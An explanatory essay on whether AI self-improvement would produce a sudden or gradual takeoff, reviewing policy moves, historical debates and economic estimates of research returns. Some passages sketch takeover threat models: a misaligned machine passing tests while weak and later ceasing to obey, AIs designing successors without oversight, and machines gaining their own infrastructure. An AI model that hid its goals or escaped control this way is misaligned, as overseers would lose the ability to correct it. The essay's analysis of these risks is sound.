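In public, the US government has mostly relied on agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety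 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord is about AI in general despite its name. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

In December the White House set a schedule under which, Reuters reported, the companies would form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

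In the race model, a common standard sets a minimum value of s. It helps if every serious competitor accepts it, because then nobody loses ground by being careful. The accord covers six American companies and no Chinese ones, and a voluntary standard is easiest to abandon when the race is closest. Auditors might make secret loyalties or hidden projects harder to conceal, but only if they could examine unreleased models. The accord does nothing to stop one company or country from getting far ahead.

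The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced the same month by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December. According to Reason (November 2026), Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This is the stage at which doubling times might suddenly shrink, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter much the same activity with sabotage.

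An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, so if even a short lead is decisive, the ban might give that lead to China. An international ban would need intrusive inspections, as Joy recognised. Shulman and Armstrong add that a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. But if nuclear weapons would still protect the country in second place, as Fearon argues, stopping first is much less dangerous than it looks. The strongest security argument against a ban therefore depends on the belief that a lead would be decisive, and that same belief is what makes superintelligence so alarming.

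### When nobody controls the winner

A state or a company wins only if its machines do what it wants. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion is a likely place to lose control, because AIs would design their successors with very little human oversight. The race increases this risk. Shulman and Armstrong point out that giving AIs more computing power speeds up their work but makes detailed human supervision impossible. A machine with the wrong goals might also pass every test while it was weak, so a government could believe it had won until its machine stopped obeying.

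Military competition gives AI systems a second route to power. If opposing forces can destroy each other in seconds, commanders who wait for human approval will lose, so both sides have a reason to let machines decide. Gubrud feared machines that surpassed human intelligence but were still committed to fighting one another, because people might die in the crossfire even if no machine was hostile to them.

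Nuclear deterrence may not work against a machine, because it has no cities or population to lose. The machine would still need power stations, chip factories and people to run them. At first, those people could refuse to help it, as they could refuse to help a company that attempted a coup. Gubrud's fully automated industry would end the machine's dependence on people, because the industry could repair and expand itself without human workers.

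## The case for a gradual transition

A lead of a few months gives one country or company power over the rest only if machines improve very quickly during those months. Several of Vinge's early critics expected superhuman AI but doubted that it would come so fast. Hanson (1998) collected their objections in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and in September the discussion moved to the extropians list for two weeks.

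Some of the critics thought machines would need a long time to become far more capable than people, while others thought the world would respond slowly even to such machines. Hanson came to think that the change might be very fast but would happen across the whole economy.

### Easy improvements come first

In his own comment, Hanson imagined an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If the task never gets harder, each round takes slightly less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each 1% gain takes 2% more work than the one before, the rounds get longer and progress slows.

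He gave several examples. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so later years of schooling add less. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores rose greatly but steadily in the twentieth century. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips became harder to design. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why this loop should become explosive.

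The chip example is the closest to a self-improving machine, since better products helped to make better ones. But in all these cases the human brain stayed the same, and only its training and tools improved. Yudkowsky conceded on the list that his series of shrinking doubling times was only an illustration of positive feedback. He still thought that once machines influenced the speed of progress, nobody could assume that progress would follow the human curve.

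Hanson also argued that if thinking becomes ten times cheaper, the economy gets a single boost and then goes on growing at its old rate. That is true unless cheaper thinking also speeds up the search for the next improvement, a possibility that economists later modelled formally.

Vinge argued that the transition would be fast because machines would run simulations faster than brains, much as brains had outpaced natural selection. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the list, objected that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while neurons ran at the same speed, and that it had hardly sped up during the twentieth century even though computers had become vastly faster. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold, and that their total power was still small compared with that of human brains.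 Hanson's facts rule out a simple link between processor speed and progress, but they are little evidence of what would happen once machines could do a researcher's whole job.

### Fast minds in a slow world

Max More questioned the assumption that superintelligence would follow "quickly and almost automatically" once machines reached the human level. He also questioned the assumption that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. Vinge quoted both assumptions in his reply.

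More objected to the first by pointing out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone drastically smarter. A machine could think faster than one person, but a community of people can also do a lot of thinking by dividing up the work. He thought speed would not make a major difference without better ideas about intelligence. He expected enormous improvements in intelligence to take years, decades or even centuries.

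This comparison leaves out a machine's ability to edit its own design, an advantage over cognitive scientists that Yudkowsky stressed. A large community is also a poor substitute for a fast thinker when each step depends on the previous result.

More's doubts about the second assumption were stronger. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments. To change the physical world, it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies working at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. One superintelligence would therefore make little difference to the world economy. Even millions of them would bring "a Surge, not a Singularity".

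More conceded that purely intellectual advances might meet fewer obstacles, and much AI research is of this kind. A researcher can test a new training method without building a factory, although a large test may occupy expensive chips for weeks. AI systems could therefore improve quickly for some time while hospitals and building sites hardly changed.

More also assumed that a superintelligence would work through existing institutions, which Vinge doubted. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that superhuman minds would still depend on everyone else for physical power, Vinge answered that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure. Neither man estimated how long building it would take. Vinge told More that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

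### Better hardware, disappointing software

Vinge thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was software. In his reply to More, he described "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software performance grows only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of hardware performance would then add the same amount to software performance, so a millionfold increase in hardware performance would add only about twenty times that amount. Vinge didn't claim this was true, but when he ranked the possible outcomes on the list that September, he put a failure to manage software complexity second, behind a very hard takeoff.

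In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) argued that this failure was already happening. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that software hardly improved as computers got faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight, because disks had grown faster than the connections to them and because many tasks take more than twice as long when they double in size. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times the computing power can handle a problem only a thousand times as large.

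Lanier also blamed the brittleness of software. A small error can stop a whole program, and programmers have to keep new code compatible with layers of old code. Some of his colleagues hoped that a growing neural network might one day have an insight and rewrite the operating system beneath it. He replied that in every known case, whatever can change quickly can't change very much. His example was bacteria, which soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

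Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism". His example was biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the human genome and did not believe that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. The example shows that experts can overlook exponential growth, but it doesn't answer Lanier's complaint that software showed no such growth.

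Modern AI provides a better answer to Lanier's objection that software demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics". A neural network learns statistical patterns from examples, and it usually improves with more computing power and data, without anyone rewriting it line by line. Lanier was right about a lot of ordinary software, but his objection applies mainly to programs that people write by hand. Vinge had said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if engineers went on building large systems by strictly predictable methods, but would expect a singularity if they turned to unpredictable methods more like those of biology.

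### Growth modes

Hanson thought that history sometimes moves quickly. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he studied estimates of world output over the past two million years. Most of these came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had derived early output mainly from population, since most people then lived near subsistence. Hanson found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fitted the record well. He added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison. The figures below come from the May 2000 version.

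| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings while it dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 so far |

To describe how one mode gives way to the next, Hanson combined an old economy x and a new economy y as follows:

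total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a = 1, the two add up. If a is large, total output follows whichever is bigger, so the change is sharp. If a is close to zero, the two depend on each other and the change is slow. The best fit was a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming.

If another mode arrived and was faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The upper figure is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, divided by 145.

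This forecast has several weaknesses. It relies on three transitions, one of which was not economic. The doubling time of 6.3 years is the rate that industry approaches in the model. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years, and since 2000 it has grown by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Judging by the number of earlier doublings, the next mode should also have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had modelled the same kind of data thought they were so bad that advanced mathematics might add little to a verbal argument. *Historical economic growth trends*, from the AI research project AI Impacts, leaves open whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

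Hanson's estimates also changed with his method. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a next doubling time of one month to four years. The abstract of another version of the growth-modes paper measures it in days, though Hanson wrote there that the data only "weakly" suggest this. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he looked at investment instead and estimated that fast growth was about a century and a half away, unless some technology greatly raised the rate of return. The record is good evidence that growth can speed up enormously, but it gives little guidance on when that will happen again or how fast growth will then be.

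### Fast without a single winner

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that whatever caused the next jump would have to affect human labour, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. Molecular manufacturing would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy. Machines that did most mental work as well as people would have a far greater effect, even if none was smarter than a person. Factories could make these machines much faster than parents and schools can raise human workers. The machines would also get cheaper as computers did, and a growing economy would spend more on improving them.

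He now expected output to double every one to four weeks or so. This range doesn't follow from the article's numbers. If output had been doubling every 15 years and growth becomes 60 to 250 times as fast, the new doubling time is between three weeks and three months.

Hanson thought the whole economy would share in this growth. A tractor or a computer has many parts, and greatly improving one of them usually makes the whole only a little better. An economy has far more parts than any machine, and most improvements come from the people who build and use things. He therefore thought it unlikely that one machine could secretly improve itself within a week and take over the world.

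The speed of the transition and the concentration of power are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are possible.

| | One project gets far ahead | Many share the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Days to months | Yudkowsky's self-improving AI | Hanson's economy of machine workers |
| Years or longer | A state or company whose lead slowly grows | More's surge |

Hanson's scenario avoids a single ruler, but it would still be hard on people who live on their wages. He expected human wages to fall below the cost of living if machines took over every task, while the owners of land and businesses became very rich. Governments would have very little time to set up anything like Moravec's pensions.

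### Can one project outrun the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about concentration for several weeks in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors for millions to develop a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to keep the best improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

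The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

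Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because a mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI could improve its own mind. This is a real difference, but it doesn't remove the need for many small insights. The AI might find them itself if it could do the work of a large community.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much competing AI projects would share. Hanson listed conditions that keep competitors close together, including leaks of information, common standards and the need to buy from one another. He pointed out that our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality. He attributed the lower inequality mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed that these conditions mattered, but he thought AI projects with different values, each hoping to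 reach a great prize first, would share less than Engelbart had with fellow scientists.

This reflected a disagreement about where intelligence comes from. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Hanson's view that "architecture is overrated". He thought AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and he admired Cyc for its attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand. If ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, projects gain a lot by trading it, whereas if it comes from a few design insights, one project might find them and have little need to trade. Current AI supports part of each view. Separately trained networks can't easily exchange their parts, but distillation lets one company copy much of what another's model can do.

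In 1998, Sandberg described the conditions under which a technology would give its first owner control over everyone else. No other technology could stop it, and the owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent similar projects, able to detect them, and willing to act despite the risk of desperate counterattacks. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions. Sandberg also doubted that a small group could lead in every field, because advanced projects need so many specialists. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. An AI that could learn every specialty and copy itself would make that group much smaller, so this argument weakens as AI becomes more general.

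### What human brains show

Yudkowsky's best historical example was the human brain, which he used to answer the objection that improvements get harder. Natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant force, and successive steps toward humans did not take exponentially longer. This suggests that there was no barrier between an ape's brain and ours, but it can't show how hard the steps beyond the human level are.

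He also thought growth curves left out his earlier distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Through most of history, the process that made improvements had stayed the same while its products got better. A few exceptions, such as sex in biology and writing in human culture, had sped up everything that followed. An AI that rewrote itself would be a far greater exception.

Hanson replied that this was a new and untested theory, and he tried to test it. If Yudkowsky was right, the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. But at most two of the five main events in one list from the fossil record matched even the second group. Hanson also thought it implausible that writing had caused the rise of farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Hanson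 admitted that the fossil record is too patchy to settle the matter, but it doesn't favour Yudkowsky's ranking.

The example is also ambiguous about speed. Humans overtook the other apes suddenly by the standards of evolution, but by Hanson's figures the early human population took 224,000 years to double. The descendants of the first few individuals with better brains took over the world only after building up tools and knowledge over a very long time.

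In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano gave another reason to be careful with the comparison with human evolution. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so there were large and easy gains to make when such abilities began to help our ancestors survive. AI developers want useful abilities from the start, so they should find those gains gradually. This argument is convincing as long as developers know what to aim for, but less so if general intelligence depends on something they haven't yet learned to measure or reward.

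### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano defined a slow takeoff by its effect on the economy. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. An eight-year doubling means growth of about 9% a year, a four-year doubling about 19%, and a one-year doubling 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

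His main argument was that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a machine before building the better one. Before an AI is excellent at AI research, another will be good at it, and people will already be using it to speed up research and earn money. A jump would require the slightly worse version to be nearly useless. Yudkowsky thought this quite possible, since a chain reaction, for example, dies out just below its threshold and grows just above it.

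AI Impacts checked whether the world economy had always followed Christiano's pattern, in which each new doubling time comes after a complete doubling that took no more than four times as long. They found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC. Output estimates for that period are very uncertain, but it falls not long after the sharper of the two economic transitions in Hanson's model, when farming overtakes hunting.

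Hanson's own forecast comes close to the limit of Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. He wrote in 2008 that if the next transition was as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable change. If growth starts from a 15-year doubling time and its rate rises by a constant percentage over those three years, output slightly more than doubles in the four years before the annual doublings begin. The takeoff therefore only just counts as slow. A transition as sharp as the arrival of farming would probably count as fast, even if everyone shared in it.

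Christiano also argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would have a larger impact on the world sooner. With increasingly useful machines, the world would change more in the years before superintelligence becomes possible than it would in the years before a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky (2021) called this way of putting it "disingenuous". He replied that the date at which superintelligence becomes possible is not fixed, because it depends on how intelligence grows with effort. People who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected AI to have its large effects later, counting from 2021. In his version of the graph, the slow curve begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks but reaches the top later. He was right that "sooner" depends on the starting point, but this dispute about dates doesn't settle whether useful but limited machines will come first.

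Yudkowsky also doubted that world output would give much warning. Laws and slow institutions might keep AI out of housing, medicine and other large industries until a superintelligence no longer needed permission. More described the same friction, but in Yudkowsky's argument it makes the transition more surprising, because machines can become very capable while output grows at its usual rate.

### How often technologies jump

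AI Impacts also studied how often technologies in general improve abruptly. In an investigation published in 2020, it examined nearly forty measured trends, such as bridge length, explosive power and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. The researchers looked for trends that people suspected of containing a jump, asked others for suggestions, and kept those with usable data. They then extended each earlier trend to calculate how many years of progress at the previous rate a new record represented. They called such a jump a discontinuity and counted it as large if it represented more than a century of progress at that rate.

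The researchers found ten events that clearly produced large discontinuities. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, which replaced a voyage of many days with a message that took hours or less. Others were the George Washington Bridge in 1931, the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and a material that became superconducting at an unusually high temperature in 1987. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. Because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, that share is an upper limit on how often an ordinary trend contains one.

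A jump in one measurement doesn't always mean a jump in what people can do. At the earlier rate of progress, explosives would have taken thousands of years to release as much energy per kilogram as nuclear weapons did, but the explosive energy a government could buy for a dollar did not clearly jump. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 suddenly made messages much faster, but it failed within weeks. Similarly, an AI might suddenly do much better on one test without transforming research or the economy.

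The study gives a reason to expect most measures of AI to improve fairly smoothly, and to ask for a specific cause when someone predicts a jump. It also shows that jumps equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate do happen, sometimes when a new method replaces an old one. It can't settle the argument about self-improvement, because none of the technologies it covers designed its own successor. Yudkowsky expects AI to be an exception for this reason.

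### What each side expected to see first

The two sides made different predictions about the years before superintelligence.

| What to watch | Gradual transition | Sudden transition |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Eight-year and four-year doublings come first | Growth stays near normal until very late |
| AI's help with AI research | Useful for years before it is excellent | Limited until a threshold, then decisive |
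| Sources of progress | Many small improvements from many groups | A few insights, perhaps from one group |
| Leading project | Rivals copy it and stay close | It moves out of reach |

Vinge suggested two more signs that a singularity, fast or slow, was approaching. The best research groups would stop running short of scientists and engineers, and people who lost their jobs to machines would no longer find work in other industries.

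Normal economic growth is only weak evidence for a sudden transition, because both sides expect it while AI is still far from human level. If the economy doubled in four years, that would be much stronger evidence for Christiano's view, since Yudkowsky's account gives little reason to expect it. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that both men would usually forecast the near future by extending existing trends, so they had trouble finding anything to bet on.

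They eventually settled on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely as Christiano had, someone who had previously considered the two equally reliable should have moved from 50% to about 67% in Yudkowsky's favour.

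## Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down

Hanson objected that the easiest improvements come first, while Yudkowsky argued that each improvement helps a machine find the next. Both can be right, in which case the outcome depends on whether machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Kurzweil wrote equations for this kind of feedback in 2005, and economists have since tried to measure how strong it is.

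### Kurzweil's equations

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* starts with W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing speed is proportional to this knowledge, and that faster computers add to it in proportion to their speed. Together these give

dW/dt = cW

so knowledge grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. He then lets the resources that people spend on computing grow exponentially too:

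dW/dt = c e^(gt) W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c e^(gt), which grows exponentially. If spending doubles every five years, so does the growth rate. He used this double exponential to explain the shrinking doubling times he saw in twentieth-century computers. The extra acceleration comes entirely from spending, so if budgets stopped growing, knowledge would go back to doubling at regular intervals.

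Kurzweil also considered

dW/dt = W^a

If a is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date. If a is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's converging series of 1996. If a is 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings still fit into a finite time.

He rejected this equation because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data fitted a double exponential. But finite matter is just as much a problem for the curve he preferred, exp(e^t), which reaches about 10^64 at t = 5, more than the number of atoms in the Solar System. Every formula of this kind must fail somewhere, so the useful question is how far progress gets before it does. The data also no longer fit a double exponential, because the doubling time of hardware stopped shrinking.

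His final equation adds a term for the value of networks:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Kurzweil gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), which actually solves dW/dt = W ln W. The correct solution is exp(Ce^t − 1), where C is a constant, which is also a double exponential. His choice of the extra term matters much more than this error. He valued a network of n users at n log n and thought the engineer Bob Metcalfe's figure of n² was too high. With Metcalfe's figure, the extra term would be W², and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date.

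### Bostrom's ratio and Yudkowsky's reactor

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated the two opposing forces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. People supply most of the effort at first, but once the machine does, optimization power rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance then stays constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to I, then dI/dt = cI², where c is a constant, and I becomes infinite at a finite date. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence increases by the same amount every year.

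Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what return a machine would get by using its intelligence to gain more intelligence. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k.

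So k determines whether the reaction grows, but the pace also depends on how long each round takes. The same is true of AI. A machine that can improve itself by rewriting its software within hours could advance far faster than one that needs a new chip factory each time, even if both gain as much from each round.

Yudkowsky described three possible cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", w units of thinking produce only log(w) units of improvement. With a million units, the first gain is 13.8, and reinvesting it adds about 0.00001 more. In the "intelligence combustion", k, the return on each round of reinvestment, is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, much as Hanson expected. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and each round of improvement is short. Yudkowsky favoured this last case, but he did not offer his comparison with a nuclear reactor as evidence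 for it. He also noted that an AI might look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium doesn't try to push out the control rods.

### What chess ratings measure

The computer scientist Edward Felten argued for something close to the fizzle on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than thirty years, the computing power available to chess programs and the quality of their algorithms both grew exponentially, yet their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

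The argument depends on the choice of scale. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means the stronger player should score 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. One could equally measure an improvement in a chess program by the extra computing power needed to produce the same gain. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does this for Stockfish, a leading chess program, and finds returns only slightly too low for runaway growth.

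A scale suited to self-improvement would measure how much sooner the next improvement arrives. Nobody has such a scale for intelligence in general, so Bostrom's formula can't yield a forecast. But more efficient software lets a laboratory run more AIs on the same chips, which can divide up the research even if none is smarter than before. Felten's argument omits this effect, but economists have built their models around it.

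### The returns model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with a toy example. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers.

Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month, and one researcher starts on a first doubling of efficiency that takes two papers. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125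 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Progress speeds up whenever the number of papers grows by a factor of less than two per doubling, because the workforce then grows faster than the work.

The general version adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research across a whole economy:

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to have more researchers at once. It is normally at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find.

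If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to A. The equation then becomes the one Kurzweil rejected, with a = 1 + λ − β, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The table shows what each value of r implies if λ = 1 and the first doubling takes one month.

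| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | Infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

The pace depends on λ as well as r. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take about 18 months in total.

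Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement. If physical limits allow little more than that on a given set of chips, getting there would take two years with an r of 0.8 and half a year with an r of 1.2. That difference would matter a great deal to governments and rival companies, but it is much smaller than the difference between stagnation and unlimited growth. Forethought makes a similar point about an r of 0.7, which would still give roughly a thirtyfold improvement within the first year.

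### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems are able to do research. If software and research effort have both been growing steadily, r is software's growth rate divided by that of research effort. Epoch AI applied this approach to several kinds of software, and Ho and Whitfill later applied it to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

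| Field | Central estimate of r | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Authors of research papers |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Authors of research papers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Authors of research papers |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Authors of research papers |
| Language models | 1.9 | Research papers |
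| Language models | about 0.96 | OpenAI's staff and computing power |
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Research across the economy |

Epoch AI trusts the chess figure most, because Stockfish's developers record the effect of each change and the number of tests they run. The figure's standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. The next four estimates each rest on a single average growth rate. Two of them also measure something other than the computing power needed to run an AI. The computer-vision data measure the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a program needs.

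The estimate for language models depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Using the number of papers, Ho and Whitfill got a central estimate of 1.9. They also gathered growth rates for OpenAI, where computing power had grown by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, in natural-log units. With a weight of two-thirds on computing, effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Software grew by 1.1, which gives an estimate of 0.96. Counting only papers on language misses some of the relevant effort, because language models also rely on ideas from other fields, such as computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's resources leaves out universities, whose research effort has probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate.

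Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4, which allowed for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities that don't show up as greater efficiency. Each of these might double the estimate. Forethought then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress came while researchers' computing power was growing. These adjustments are largely guesswork, and they are larger than most of the differences between the measured values.

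The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), thought supporters of the hypothesis needed much stronger evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He argued that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that hardware will run into physical limits, and that exponentially more computing power often produces only steady gains in performance. He also thought Bostrom had given too little evidence that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, would stay low.

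To show that ideas get harder to find, Thorstad pointed out that keeping chips on their usual doubling schedule took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort, during which the number of transistors on a chip doubled some twenty times. The example suggests an r of about 5, and Forethought reports similar figures for hardware. Progress in chips did not run away, because people did the research and their number did not double whenever chips improved. A runaway can continue even as ideas get much harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows even faster. Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer.

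### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, its progress would depend on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers and computing power start out equally important, a thousand times as many researchers would multiply total research effort by 266 with a σ of 2, by 32 with a σ of 1, and by only about 2 with a σ of 0.5. In the last case, adding even more researchers would make almost no difference.

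*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought much more of it per employee. From the strength of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated that σ is 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace computing power. A runaway then requires only that r be greater than 1.

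Their other version of the model assumes that researchers have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the best current AI models. These AI models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not help unless they can also run more experiments. A runaway would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

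The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 annual observations and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. This keeps the number of possible full-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate suggesting that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

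Ho and Whitfill considered an intermediate case in which σ equals 1 and computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort. AI researchers would contribute only the remaining third, so the estimates of r have to be divided by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates below 1.

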